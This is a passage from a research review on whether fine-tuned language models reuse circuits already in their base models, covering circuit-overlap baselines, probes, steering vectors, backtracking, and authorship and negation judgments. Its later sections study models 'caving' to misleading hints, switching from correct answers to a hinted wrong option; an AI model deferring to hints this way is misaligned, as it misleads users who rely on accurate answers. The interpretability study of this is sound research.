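Neither low nor high overlap proves whether two mechanisms are the same. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, the Mary-and-John task and school science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the top-scoring 10% of heads and MLP layers. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of its examples.

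These circuits were stable but not specific to their tasks. For the median model and task, the shared circuit covered 89% of the components that mattered in a single example. But under the main search method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. When Li and Subramani compared the circuits that two search methods found for the same task, the similarity was 0.23.

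By that measure, the addition circuit overlaps more with the Mary-and-John circuit than with the addition circuit found by a second method. Much of the overlap comes from MLP layers that seem to matter for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. A fine-tuned model's circuit could therefore share more than half of its components with the base model's circuit for reasons unrelated to the task in question.

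Circuits of single neurons had the reverse problem. Ablating a task's own neurons did 29 points more damage than ablating another task's, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of those that mattered in any one example. Circuits made of finer units are more specific to a task but less stable across examples, so a base model and its fine-tuned version might look similar when compared by heads but different when compared by neurons.

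Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected neurons separately for each question. For example, a model correctly answers "Scar" to a two-step question about *The Lion King* whose first step leads to Simba. Yavuz copied neuron activations from the first-step question into the model's run on the two-step question, and picked the 12 neurons that did most to push the answer towards "Simba". Across three small base models, with 10 or 11 such questions each, copying all 12 together changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never changed it.

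Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. The groups had much weaker effects on other questions. This is good evidence that a list of 12 neurons is rarely a unique description of a circuit, though disrupting an answer is easier than producing one. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also disrupted answers considerably, so the disjoint subsets need not be separate circuits for computing the answer.

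In a simpler experiment in the same study, Yavuz chose 12 neurons that seemed important when a model named capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. Yet replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The neurons contributed to the model's performance, but they don't appear to have carried information about the particular country. Such a group could pass an ablation test both before and after fine-tuning and be mistaken for a preserved mechanism for recalling capitals.

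### Running the same search on frozen and trained weights

When a fine-tuned model's circuit is larger or smaller than the base model's, the difference could come from the weights or from the search used to find the circuits. Senthil Kumar's experiment separates the two. Circuit Condensation trains a model to perform a behaviour through fewer edges. Each round ranks the remaining edges, cuts up to 30% of them, and trains a LoRA adapter so that the model reproduces its original output using only the edges that are left. The method undoes the round if task accuracy drops by more than 5 points or prediction of ordinary text gets more than 5% worse.

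For comparison, Senthil Kumar ran the same loop without the training step, so the weights stayed frozen. Across four tasks and eight models, the frozen version gave a larger circuit in 29 of 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4. Since the ranking, the cutting schedule and the stopping rule were the same, the difference must come from the change in weights. Prakash and colleagues had no such control for the doubling in size they reported.

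A circuit that a standard search found in the original model typically contained every edge of the condensed one. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, while a comparable circuit from the frozen model needed 61. Of those 24 heads, 17 were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had named. The condensed circuit kept all three main name movers and five of the eight backups.

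Judged by its edges, the condensed circuit was already there. But the frozen search usually couldn't find a circuit with so few edges that did the task, so the old edges seem to have become able to do it without the others. This isn't proof, because a step-by-step search can miss a small circuit that exists. The model's behaviour hardly changed. In the median run, the condensed circuit gave the original model's answer 96.5% of the time. A circuit can evidently shrink severalfold without the model learning to do anything new, so circuit size is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning added a capability.

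Condensation is an unusual kind of fine-tuning because it aims for a small circuit. Senthil Kumar also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on the same tasks, and the resulting circuits were about half the size of those in the frozen models. In the box study, circuits were more than twice their original size after arithmetic training. Nobody has yet applied the same search method to models from both kinds of training, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the training rather than the search.

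### What a comparison has to beat

Anyone who claims that fine-tuning changed a circuit should first run the same search several times on each model, with fresh prompts each time, and check that base and fine-tuned circuits differ by more than two circuits from the same model do. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from repeated searches have a Jaccard similarity of 0.39, so a similarity of 0.37 between a base model's circuit and its fine-tuned version's would be little evidence of a change.

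Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend routinely resampling the prompts and repeating the whole search. Their own tests, which included Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, used 100 resampled datasets. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest at least five searches for models with a billion parameters or more. Finding their 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, which may explain why repeats are rare.

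The wording of the prompts has to match as well. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that a better search method can substantially reduce the variation in the circuits found across batches of similar prompts. Circuits found with differently worded prompts vary for another reason, which is that different templates tend to activate different circuits in the same model. Testing a base model in plain text and its fine-tuned version in chat format would mix this effect with the effect of training.

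A claim that the circuit persisted needs a second baseline, the overlap with circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits for two unrelated tasks can have a Jaccard similarity of 0.56, so the same score between base and fine-tuned components is not enough to show persistence. The containment of 0.75 for the box circuits is hard to interpret either way. Prakash and colleagues report one circuit per model, so we can't tell how many of the 72 heads a second search of Llama-7B would have found.

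Researchers should then test function instead of overlap. They can easily adapt the transfer test from the Pythia study to fine-tuning by adding the parts that the search selected only in the fine-tuned model to the shared ones, then running both models on the combined set. If the added parts help only the fine-tuned model, training changed something about them or about how the model uses them. If they help the base model too, it could already use them, and they are new only in the search results.

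Prakash and colleagues came close to this test when they ran the untuned Llama-7B using only the heads in Goat's circuit, and then using only those in FLoat's. Some of Goat's additional heads were evidently useful before any arithmetic training, but FLoat's additional heads helped the base model little.

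## Information the base model holds but does not use

Comparing two circuits assumes that the base model has a circuit for the task. Under the weakest definition of "pre-existing", the base model only has to encode the relevant information, even if its output doesn't depend on it. Researchers usually look for such unused information with linear probes and steering vectors.

### What a probe and a steering vector can establish

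A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of a model's activations, w · h + b, where h is the activation vector at one layer and token. If the probe works, a later component could read the property with one set of weights, though possibly none does.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information seems to come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.

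*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes a better test of whether a model uses a property: remove the property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Removing it cleanly is difficult. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) finds that the original removal method did less damage than random removal in two of three cases, while two more exact methods did not have this problem.

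A steering vector intervenes directly. The researcher averages the activations from examples with some behaviour, subtracts an average for comparison, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

v = mean(h, with the behaviour) − mean(h, for comparison)

h′ = h + αv

If steering along a direction changes the output, later layers respond to that direction, but the model may still not use it in normal operation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined one effective steering vector in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in the model's own activations when the prompt demonstrates the task properly. Steering at the size of that natural change had almost no effect.

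Success with a probe does not predict success with steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a small Gemma model that perfectly separated questions about real and invented entities, but adding it made the model invent more answers. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) report the same kind of reversal in three models, consistently enough that flipping the vector's sign often corrects the steering.

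### The backtracking direction

The best-known case of an unused representation comes from *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compared base Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same network fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The distilled model often backtracks, dropping one line of reasoning and trying another, typically with the word "Wait". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) had found backtracking more common in five distilled models than in five baseline models, and shown that steering could control it.

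Ward and colleagues had the distilled model write solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. They then ran both the distilled model and the base model on this same text. For each model, they took layer-10 activations from roughly 13 to 8 tokens before each marked sentence, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted the average activation over the solutions.

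The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions in a space this large would be close to 0. Some similarity is expected, because one model is a modified copy of the other and both were reading the same text. Cosines for other pairs of directions, such as those for deductive steps, would help show whether 0.74 is unusually high.

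The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations by adding random noise, adding the average activation, amplifying the existing activations, and steering with vectors for deduction and for setting up the problem. All had much weaker effects, though noise noticeably increased the use of "Wait". The base model's vector doesn't directly raise the score of "wait" or "but" when projected onto the output vocabulary, so it must work through later computation.

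However, the direction poorly predicts when the model backtracks. It is active throughout ordinary text, including where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Steering with the direction works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect the direction is one of several signals the model combines, and they describe their result as an existence proof from a single reasoning model.

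The researchers' measure of backtracking is also rough, since it counts how often the output contains "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o labeled 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking when there was no steering, and 48% at the higher steering strengths. By the researchers' own reading, the figure was about 83%. The measure is a bigger problem for the negative result, because a base model that backtracked without using those words would score zero.

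### Repurposed, or newly connected?

Something in the first ten layers of the base model already responds to the text that precedes a backtrack and writes the result in a direction that the distilled model can use. Fine-tuning apparently added the route from this direction to backtracking.

Ward and colleagues suggest in their abstract that fine-tuning "repurposes pre-existing representations to form new behavioral circuits". Both halves of that phrase go slightly beyond the evidence. "Repurposes" implies that the direction had an earlier purpose, but no experiment shows the base model using it for anything. The obvious test would be to remove it from the base model and look for damage. The evidence for "new behavioral circuits" is that one vector has different effects in the two models. This is good evidence that the models respond differently to the vector, but the researchers didn't trace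 the heads or edges responsible.

The comparison also has a gap, because each model was steered while writing its own text, and a base model may rarely write the kind of deliberation in which backtracking makes sense. Steering the base model halfway through one of the distilled model's solutions would help to show whether it lacks the route or uses it only in the right context, just as some mechanisms run only in a particular prompt format.

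The researchers guess that the direction represents something more abstract than backtracking. Confidence is a natural candidate. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from how confident three reasoning models claimed to be in their answers. This direction controlled backtracking about as well as one computed from backtracking itself, but the backtracking direction had little effect on stated confidence. Ward and colleagues' vector also comes from examples of backtracking, so it can't simply be equated with confidence.

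Their broader suggestion, that base models may have latent reasoning capabilities, is harder to support for this pair of models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, optimised a steering vector in the base model for each of several kinds of reasoning step, and used the fine-tuned model to determine when to apply each one. If the base model already had the mechanisms, this should have closed much of the accuracy gap between the two models. For Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, it closed 1.2% of the gap on one set of maths problems and widened the gap by 3.4% and 5.5% on two others. For four pairs in which the fine-tuned model was trained with reinforcement learning, it closed about 76% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms, but they acknowledge that their vectors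 may have failed to capture existing ones.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) describes another case, a model fine-tuned to report when someone has injected a steering vector into its activations. In the fine-tuned model, a simple linear formula predicts how the injected vector changes by the time it reaches a late layer. A similar formula works nearly as well for the base model (a cosine of 0.79, against 0.83 for the fine-tuned model), but the change it predicts doesn't trigger a report in the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning seems to have redirected an existing pathway to a new destination, where the information it carries can affect the model's answer.

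### Encoding and readout

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) divides a judgment into two steps. Encoding turns the input into internal states that represent the relevant property, and readout turns those states into an answer. A base model that encodes a property but does not use it lacks a working readout.

Laubrock asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether a human or an AI had written German texts. He measured sensitivity as d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if a model ranks the texts the wrong way round. At a d′ of 1, the AI text in a random pair of one human and one AI text gets the higher "AI" score 76% of the time. Probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers mostly had a d′ near zero, and some were well below it.

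Post-training made the answers worse on average, changing sensitivity (d′) by −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version on the same prompt. These figures measure how strongly the models leaned towards each answer, because in most conditions they gave nearly every text the same answer. The change varied considerably with the prompt's wording, although the average over three prompts was similar, at −0.29. Evidently, a model can encode a property clearly and complete post-training without learning to use it.

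Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, in which the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models (a perfect score on this set is a d′ of 4.54). The answers from the base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored −0.88, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to 4.54. The same stage raised OLMo 2, another open model, from 0.80 to 3.36. Two other base models already answered perfectly.

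The truth of the negated statements was available both before and after fine-tuning, as the perfect probe scores show, but its encoding changed. Laubrock trained a second probe on simple statements without "not" and then applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, it classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true, as if its direction encoded only whether the city and country belonged together. After fine-tuning, it classified them correctly.

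### Why a changed readout can begin in the early layers

Readout can begin in the lower layers, alongside encoding, because the question's tokens and the final token, which produces the answer, can read from the text through attention at every layer. If fine-tuning changed the query weights in layer 4 so that the question's tokens attended more to long nouns and less to slang, the text's own activations might barely change, but every later layer would use a different summary of the text.

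Laubrock tested where the change was by stitching, or running the lower layers of one model and passing the result to the upper layers of the other. The table gives d′ for the textbook summaries. Both models have 32 layers, and the number in brackets is how many lower layers came from the model named first in the column heading.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Base below, fine-tuned above | Fine-tuned below, base above |
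|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (8) | −0.50 (8) |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (16) | −0.48 (6) |

The lower part of each hybrid determines its score, which indicates that the last layers are not responsible. The size of the effects is less reliable, because the two Apertus hybrids score outside the range of the models they came from. The pattern held only partly on the chat messages, where early base layers removed the effect of fine-tuning but early fine-tuned layers didn't produce it. For the negated statements, the repair depended on the middle layers, mostly layers 9 to 16.

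Early layers process the text as well as the question, so stitching alone can't distinguish a change in how the model encodes the text from a change in how it reads out that encoding. Laubrock swapped activations between the two versions at selected tokens. On the textbook summaries, swapping activations at the text's tokens had no effect from layer 14 upwards, while swapping them at later tokens transferred much or all of the difference between the versions. This fits a changed readout, although in the lower half of Apertus, activations at the text's tokens also carried part of the difference.

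The negated statements in OLMo 2 were an exception. Replacing the base model's layer 12 activations for the statement alone with those from the fine-tuned model produced 82% of the improvement, even though every later layer was unchanged. For these statements, fine-tuning had largely changed the encoding, and the base model's later layers could already use the improved version. In Apertus, the same replacement never produced more than 23% of the improvement.

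### Two thousand labels

Laubrock tested whether training data can determine the readout by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 added judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a news article. The table gives d′ for the model's answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test texts | Conversations only | With random labels | With correct labels |
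|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the fourth, chat messages. A probe could still identify who wrote the messages with about the same accuracy as before. The model had probably learned to rely on signs of AI authorship in news, some of which indicate human authorship in chats.

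Laubrock checked this by fitting a probe to the untuned base model's representations of news articles and applying it to the 300 chat messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models fine-tuned on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of models fine-tuned on random labels. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences from the same articles had lower correlations with the answers of the correct-label models (0.32 and 0.43). Those models therefore seem to draw on something the base model already represented, even where it leads to wrong answers.

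This doesn't explain why ordinary post-training made the answers worse. The conversations-only condition didn't reproduce the decline seen in the official OLMo 2 model. A search of that model's fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false and none to judge authorship. That is consistent with the improvement on negated statements, but it is only a correlation.

### Is a representation enough for a circuit?

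The best argument for counting unused information as part of a pre-existing circuit is that the base model needs working components and edges to compute it. For example, to encode whether a negated statement is true, the model must combine a fact with the word "not". If fine-tuning then only connects the result to the answer, most of the circuit may already have existed in the base model. The news experiment supports this view, since a modest number of labels was enough to make the answers follow a signal that was already there.

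However, a model can encode information with almost no circuit. In the authorship study, a probe on the average of the input word vectors, before any layer had run, scored 1.48 on the chat messages, about as well as probes deep in the network. Simple word counts scored higher, at 1.73. If information this easy to read from the input words counted as a pre-existing circuit, a base model would have one for nearly anything its vocabulary reveals. A circuit also has to carry out the task, and amplifying the base model's backtracking direction produced no backtracking.

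The second argument is stronger. A pre-existing representation is latent capacity, and shows at most that the first part of a circuit was in place. Showing even this requires evidence that encoding the property took some computation, and that the fine-tuned model uses the same representation rather than another one with the same content. A probe that succeeds in both models establishes neither point, but the backtracking study provides some evidence for the second by steering the distilled model with a vector from the base model.

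## Mechanisms the base model runs only under other conditions

A base model can contain a complete circuit, including the readout, and still fail a test that the fine-tuned model passes, because the test prompts don't activate the circuit. A different prompt is enough to make such a circuit affect the answer, which isn't true of information that has no readout.

Aristotle made a similar distinction in *On the Soul*. One person is a potential knower of grammar simply because he is human and could learn it. Another has learned grammar but isn't using it. A third is using it now, to recognise a particular letter A. The first can become an actual knower only through instruction, which changes him. The second can use his knowledge at will, "in the absence of any external counteracting cause", and Aristotle thinks this no more alters him than building a house alters a builder.

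Instruction corresponds to training a language model, which changes its weights. Using what one has learned corresponds to running the model on a suitable prompt, which doesn't change them. A base model is like the silent grammarian if some prompt makes it run the mechanism without further training.

### Masks and finks

Philosophers have long tried to analyse abilities in terms of what would happen under certain conditions. On the conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) surveys, a person has an ability if they would do the thing if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the matching analysis for objects:

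x is disposed to M when C, if and only if x would M if C were the case

Two of the standard counterexamples bear on fine-tuning. In one, a fragile glass is wrapped in packing material. It would not break if struck, yet it still seems fragile. The packing masks the disposition by blocking the process that leads from the blow to the break. The other is a dead electrical wire connected to a device, called a fink, that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead until then.

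An unfamiliar prompt format can hide an ability that a base model has. Fine-tuning the model to test for that ability may instead create it, so researchers could wrongly conclude that the base model already had it.

Some philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, deny that dispositions can be masked. They say the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. But an exact duplicate without packing is plainly disposed to break when struck, so anyone who thinks dispositions depend only on an object's own make-up must say the same of the packed glass. A model's make-up is its weights, which are the same whatever the prompt. A claim about a base model can largely avoid this dispute by naming its conditions. Saying "it follows hints in plain text" instead of "it follows hints" makes a claim that can be true on either view.

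### Prompts that reveal an ability and prompts that supply one

A language model doesn't obviously try to do anything, so the conditional analysis needs adapting. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They identify the model with its architecture and parameters, and count the prompt format and sampling method as background conditions.

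"Some set of background conditions" is broad enough to include prompts that contain the answer. A model that reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" will probably give the right sum without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin's test changes the prompt in two ways. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. With this prompt, changing 23 to 24 would leave the answer at 57, so the model's correct answer doesn't count as adding.

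Their account also implies that a fair comparison may require different prompts for different models, because the same prompt can lower one model's performance more than another's. Using different prompts is a sensible way to compare abilities, but it isn't enough to compare circuits. A base model might do a task in plain text with one set of heads, while its fine-tuned version does it in chat format with a different set. The amplification claim would then be false even though both models have the ability.

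### Wrappers over planted capabilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided having to work out what the original model could do by building in the capability themselves. They compiled some models with Tracr, a library that turns a small program directly into transformer weights. They trained others from scratch on strings from an artificial grammar, with special tokens at the start to identify the task. Then they fine-tuned the models on a related task.

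Suppose the base model counts the a's in a string, and the fine-tuning task is to count the b's. If every training string has exactly three more b's than a's, the model can get them all right by counting the a's and adding three. It would then answer five instead of two for a new string with two a's and two b's. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If the original capability is f and the wrapper is g, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

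They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capability, and that the wrapper was often confined to a small part of the network. Removing a few weights or neurons made the model do its old task again. A linear probe could still recover the old answers, and a little more training on the original data restored the behaviour. They reported supporting evidence from language models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories.

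This shows that a model can stop doing something while keeping the mechanism for it, and the evidence is unusually clean because the capability was planted. But Jain and colleagues count a capability as present if a linear probe at any layer gives the right output, which is closer to showing that the model encodes the information than that it has a working circuit. The pruning result is better evidence than the probe because the pruned model does the old task itself.

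Jain and colleagues planted the capabilities they studied, so their experiments can't show how often a natural base model already has a mechanism relevant to a new task. In some experiments, they also chose the correlation that made the planted capability useful. Their task tokens specified which capability each prompt required, whereas an ordinary prompt may require several at once. The wrapper hides an old behaviour in the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show whether a natural base model has a hidden mechanism that fine-tuning reveals.

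### Four kinds of hint, eight heads

The most detailed evidence on natural models comes from Gupta and colleagues' study of misleading hints. They used multiple-choice questions with four kinds of hint towards a wrong option:

- a user's suggestion that this option is right
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- an example earlier in the prompt that gives the same question the wrong answer

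They call it caving when a model that answers correctly without the hint switches to the hinted option.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers took cases where a fine-tuned model had switched its answer to follow the hint. They replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many answers this corrected. They then patched the top eight heads together on examples not used for the ranking, apart from a small overlap in Llama. This reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

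The eight heads could have been specialized, with two for each kind of hint. To check, Gupta and colleagues chose heads using only three kinds of hint and tested them on the fourth. In the Llama model and Gemma-2-9B, these heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches, which is good evidence that the mechanism is largely shared.

The result is weaker in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the top eight heads reversed 44% of the switches and the top sixteen reversed 58%. It also barely holds for free-form answers. On open trivia questions, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2B, while patching random heads reversed at most 7.1%. In Llama, patching the circuit reversed 7.1%, only one more switch than the best random set.

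These tests all used fine-tuned models. For base models reading plain text, Gupta and colleagues replaced the attention output of one whole layer at a time. The most effective layer accounted for about half of the caving in both the base models (51%) and the fine-tuned ones (54%), and it was the same layer in three of five pairs. But each layer contains many heads, and Gupta and colleagues did not patch them individually in the base models, so this is only rough evidence that the same heads cause the caving in both.

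### A format that only one model can read

The next table gives the caving rates of base and fine-tuned models in both formats. Each comparison uses only items that both models answered correctly without the hint.

| Model | Plain text, base → fine-tuned | Chat format, base → fine-tuned | Items compared, plain / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 58% | 0% → 48% | 173 / 40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% → 62% | 0% → 62% | 93 / 37 |
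| Gemma-2-9B | 71% → 25% | 2% → 37% | 207 / 51 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% → 43% | 19% → 77% | 142 / 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% → 19% | 46% → 14% | 254 / 207 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% → 8% | 20% → 15% | 294 / 88 |

In chat format, the first four models cave more after fine-tuning, so a researcher who tested only that format would conclude that fine-tuning taught them to cave. In plain text, the increase reverses in Llama and Gemma-2-9B and disappears in Gemma-2-2B. Only OLMo still shows an increase, and it is no longer statistically significant when Gupta and colleagues measure caving from the text the models generate instead of from the scores for the answer letters.

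The chat comparison is misleading because these four base models answer only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in that format without a hint, which leaves few items to compare, and those may be unusual. For example, a base model that mostly repeats one letter would sometimes be right by luck and would then repeat that letter regardless of the hint. The two Qwen base models provide a useful check because they perform better in the chat format, and they show no increase in either format.

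In chat format, these models seldom reach a right answer that a hint could overturn, so a lack of overturned answers is little evidence that they resist hints. The packed glass is therefore not quite the right comparison, because packing blocks the effect of a blow that has landed.

A format that only one of the models can handle makes an old mechanism look new. Researchers can catch this by reporting each model's accuracy without the hint in every format they use. If both models can handle the same format, as they can here, the comparison should use it. If there is no such format, the only option left is to follow Harding and Sharadin's advice and find the best prompt for each model. Testing the fine-tuned model in both formats would then show how much the format alone matters.

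### Eight turns of dialogue

Gupta and colleagues also got the Llama base model to cave in chat format without changing its weights. Before the test question, they placed eight ordinary question-and-answer exchanges written as turns between a user and an assistant. For comparison, they put the same text in a single user message, without the roles. The table covers 383 items that they chose before running any model.

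| Model and prompt | Right without hint | Rise in probability of hinted option | Caving among items right without hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 48% | 0.31 | 77% |
| Base, chat format | 3% | 0.06 | 0% |
| Base, chat, after eight turns | 25% | 0.14 | 46% |
| Base, chat, same text without roles | 14% | 0.04 | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, chat format | 56% | 0.47 | 63% |

The first four rows use the same weights, so the differences between them must come from the prompt. By Aristotle's test, this base model already has the mechanism. It also matters whether the effect is stronger in the last row than in the first, and the answer depends on the measure. The hint raises the wrong option's probability more in the fine-tuned model, but it overturns a larger share of the base model's right answers. This may be because the base model's answers were less certain to begin with, so a smaller change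 in probability could overturn them.

The eight turns also helped the model answer correctly, so it had more correct answers to abandon. To allow for this, Gupta and colleagues looked only at the 41 items that the model got right with both versions of the added text. It abandoned its answer on 19 of them after the turns with roles and on none after the text without roles. They had not planned this comparison, and the 41 items come from only 11 questions. The effect was weaker in Gemma-2-2B, which abandoned its answer on 7 of 42 items with roles and none without.

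Next, they patched six heads they had identified in the fine-tuned Llama model. Three were "readers", whose strongest attention usually falls on the letter of the hinted option. The other three were "writers", which mostly attend elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer. Patching all six in the base model reversed 53% of the switches that the dialogue turns had caused, compared with 2% on average for random heads. This is the most direct evidence that the base model runs the mechanism through the same heads. However, the readers alone reversed only 2%, so nearly all of the effect came from the writers.

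### Two hundred examples

Fine-tuning the Llama base model with LoRA on 200 general assistant examples had a larger effect. Gupta and colleagues tested the resulting model in chat format on 400 items where another fine-tuned Llama had given in to the hint. It chose the hinted option 86% to 94% of the time across three runs, compared with 80% for the full supervised model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. The untuned base model chose it about 22% of the time on similar items.

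The choice of items may exaggerate the effect, but on the 383 unselected items the hinted option's probability rose by the same amount (0.47) in the 200-example model and the full one. The eight heads also reversed 54% to 73% of the small models' switches. Even 200 examples of code raised the rate to 81% to 91%, although the eight heads then accounted for less of the effect (37% to 58%).

On its own, this experiment can't rule out a fink, since 50 training steps might have built something new. But the training examples contained no hints, and the base model already followed hints in plain text. Training seems more likely to have made the chat format usable than to have taught the model to follow hints.

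### Where the weights differ

If fine-tuning had rebuilt the six heads to follow hints, restoring their original weights should weaken the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the fine-tuned model. The model then chose the hinted option 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. The same experiment in Gemma-2-2B also had little effect.

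This result is informative only if copying weights can change the behaviour at all. In a control experiment, copying just the MLP weights of the first two layers from the fine-tuned model into the base model raised the rate of choosing the hinted option from 21% to 57%, and accuracy without hints from 3% to 22%. Copying all the weights of the first twelve layers raised these figures to 90% and 72%, compared with 80% and 74% for the fine-tuned model.

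The control may be more informative than the test it was meant to support. All six heads are in later layers, so they still had their base weights in this hybrid, yet it answered questions and followed hints about as well as the fine-tuned model. Much of the difference between the two models therefore seems to come from how the early layers process the prompt. Gupta and colleagues didn't patch the heads in the hybrid, so nobody has checked that it follows hints through the same six heads. They claim only that training did not build this circuit, since other weights in these heads and other parts of the network may have changed.

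A smaller intervention had a similar effect. Adding the average difference between the two models' activations at layer 12 to the base model made it choose the hinted option 87% of the time, compared with 18% for a random direction. The backtracking direction had no such effect on its base model. The base model steered with the layer 12 difference still answered only 40% of questions correctly without a hint, about half the fine-tuned model's 79%.

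### Between two stages of training

Once a model can use the mechanism in chat format, later training can change how strongly it does so. Gupta and colleagues compared models after DPO with the same models after the final reinforcement-learning stage. The hint's effect on the wrong option's probability was larger after the final stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The increases were modest, at about 7.5 percentage points in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on hints of graded strength. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights had barely changed.

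To see where the difference came from, they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the first reader. Everything else used the checkpoint's own weights. If S is the hint's effect on the wrong option's probability, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

M = (S after swap − S before swap) / (S of the other checkpoint − S before swap)

For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo, so the change in attention accounts for most of this small difference. Both checkpoints had already been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the swap shows how reinforcement learning strengthened the effect, but not whether the base model had the circuit.

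Gupta and colleagues had required the middle layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set of layers. Tulu did not meet this requirement with the first controls, because random sets that included layer 17, which contains the main writer, moved 63% to 74% of the difference. A second round of controls, which also excluded layer 17, always moved less than 30%. These results support the conclusion that the effect runs through the circuit's part of the network, but not that it is specific to the six middle layers.

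The study reports thirteen such failures to meet rules set in advance. Eight, including this one, concern how reinforcement learning changes attention:

- Scaling attention to the hint was supposed to move at least 60% of the difference in all four comparisons, but moved 51% in one.
- Scaling it only at the reader heads should also have moved 60%. It moved about 36% in OLMo and nothing in Tulu.
- In OLMo, scaling the middle layers alone had 54% of the effect of scaling every layer in one direction, short of the required 60%.
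- For new kinds of hint, one random control in Tulu moved 47%, above the limit of 30%.
- A fixed shift to the queries moved 23% to 24% in OLMo, below the 30% threshold.
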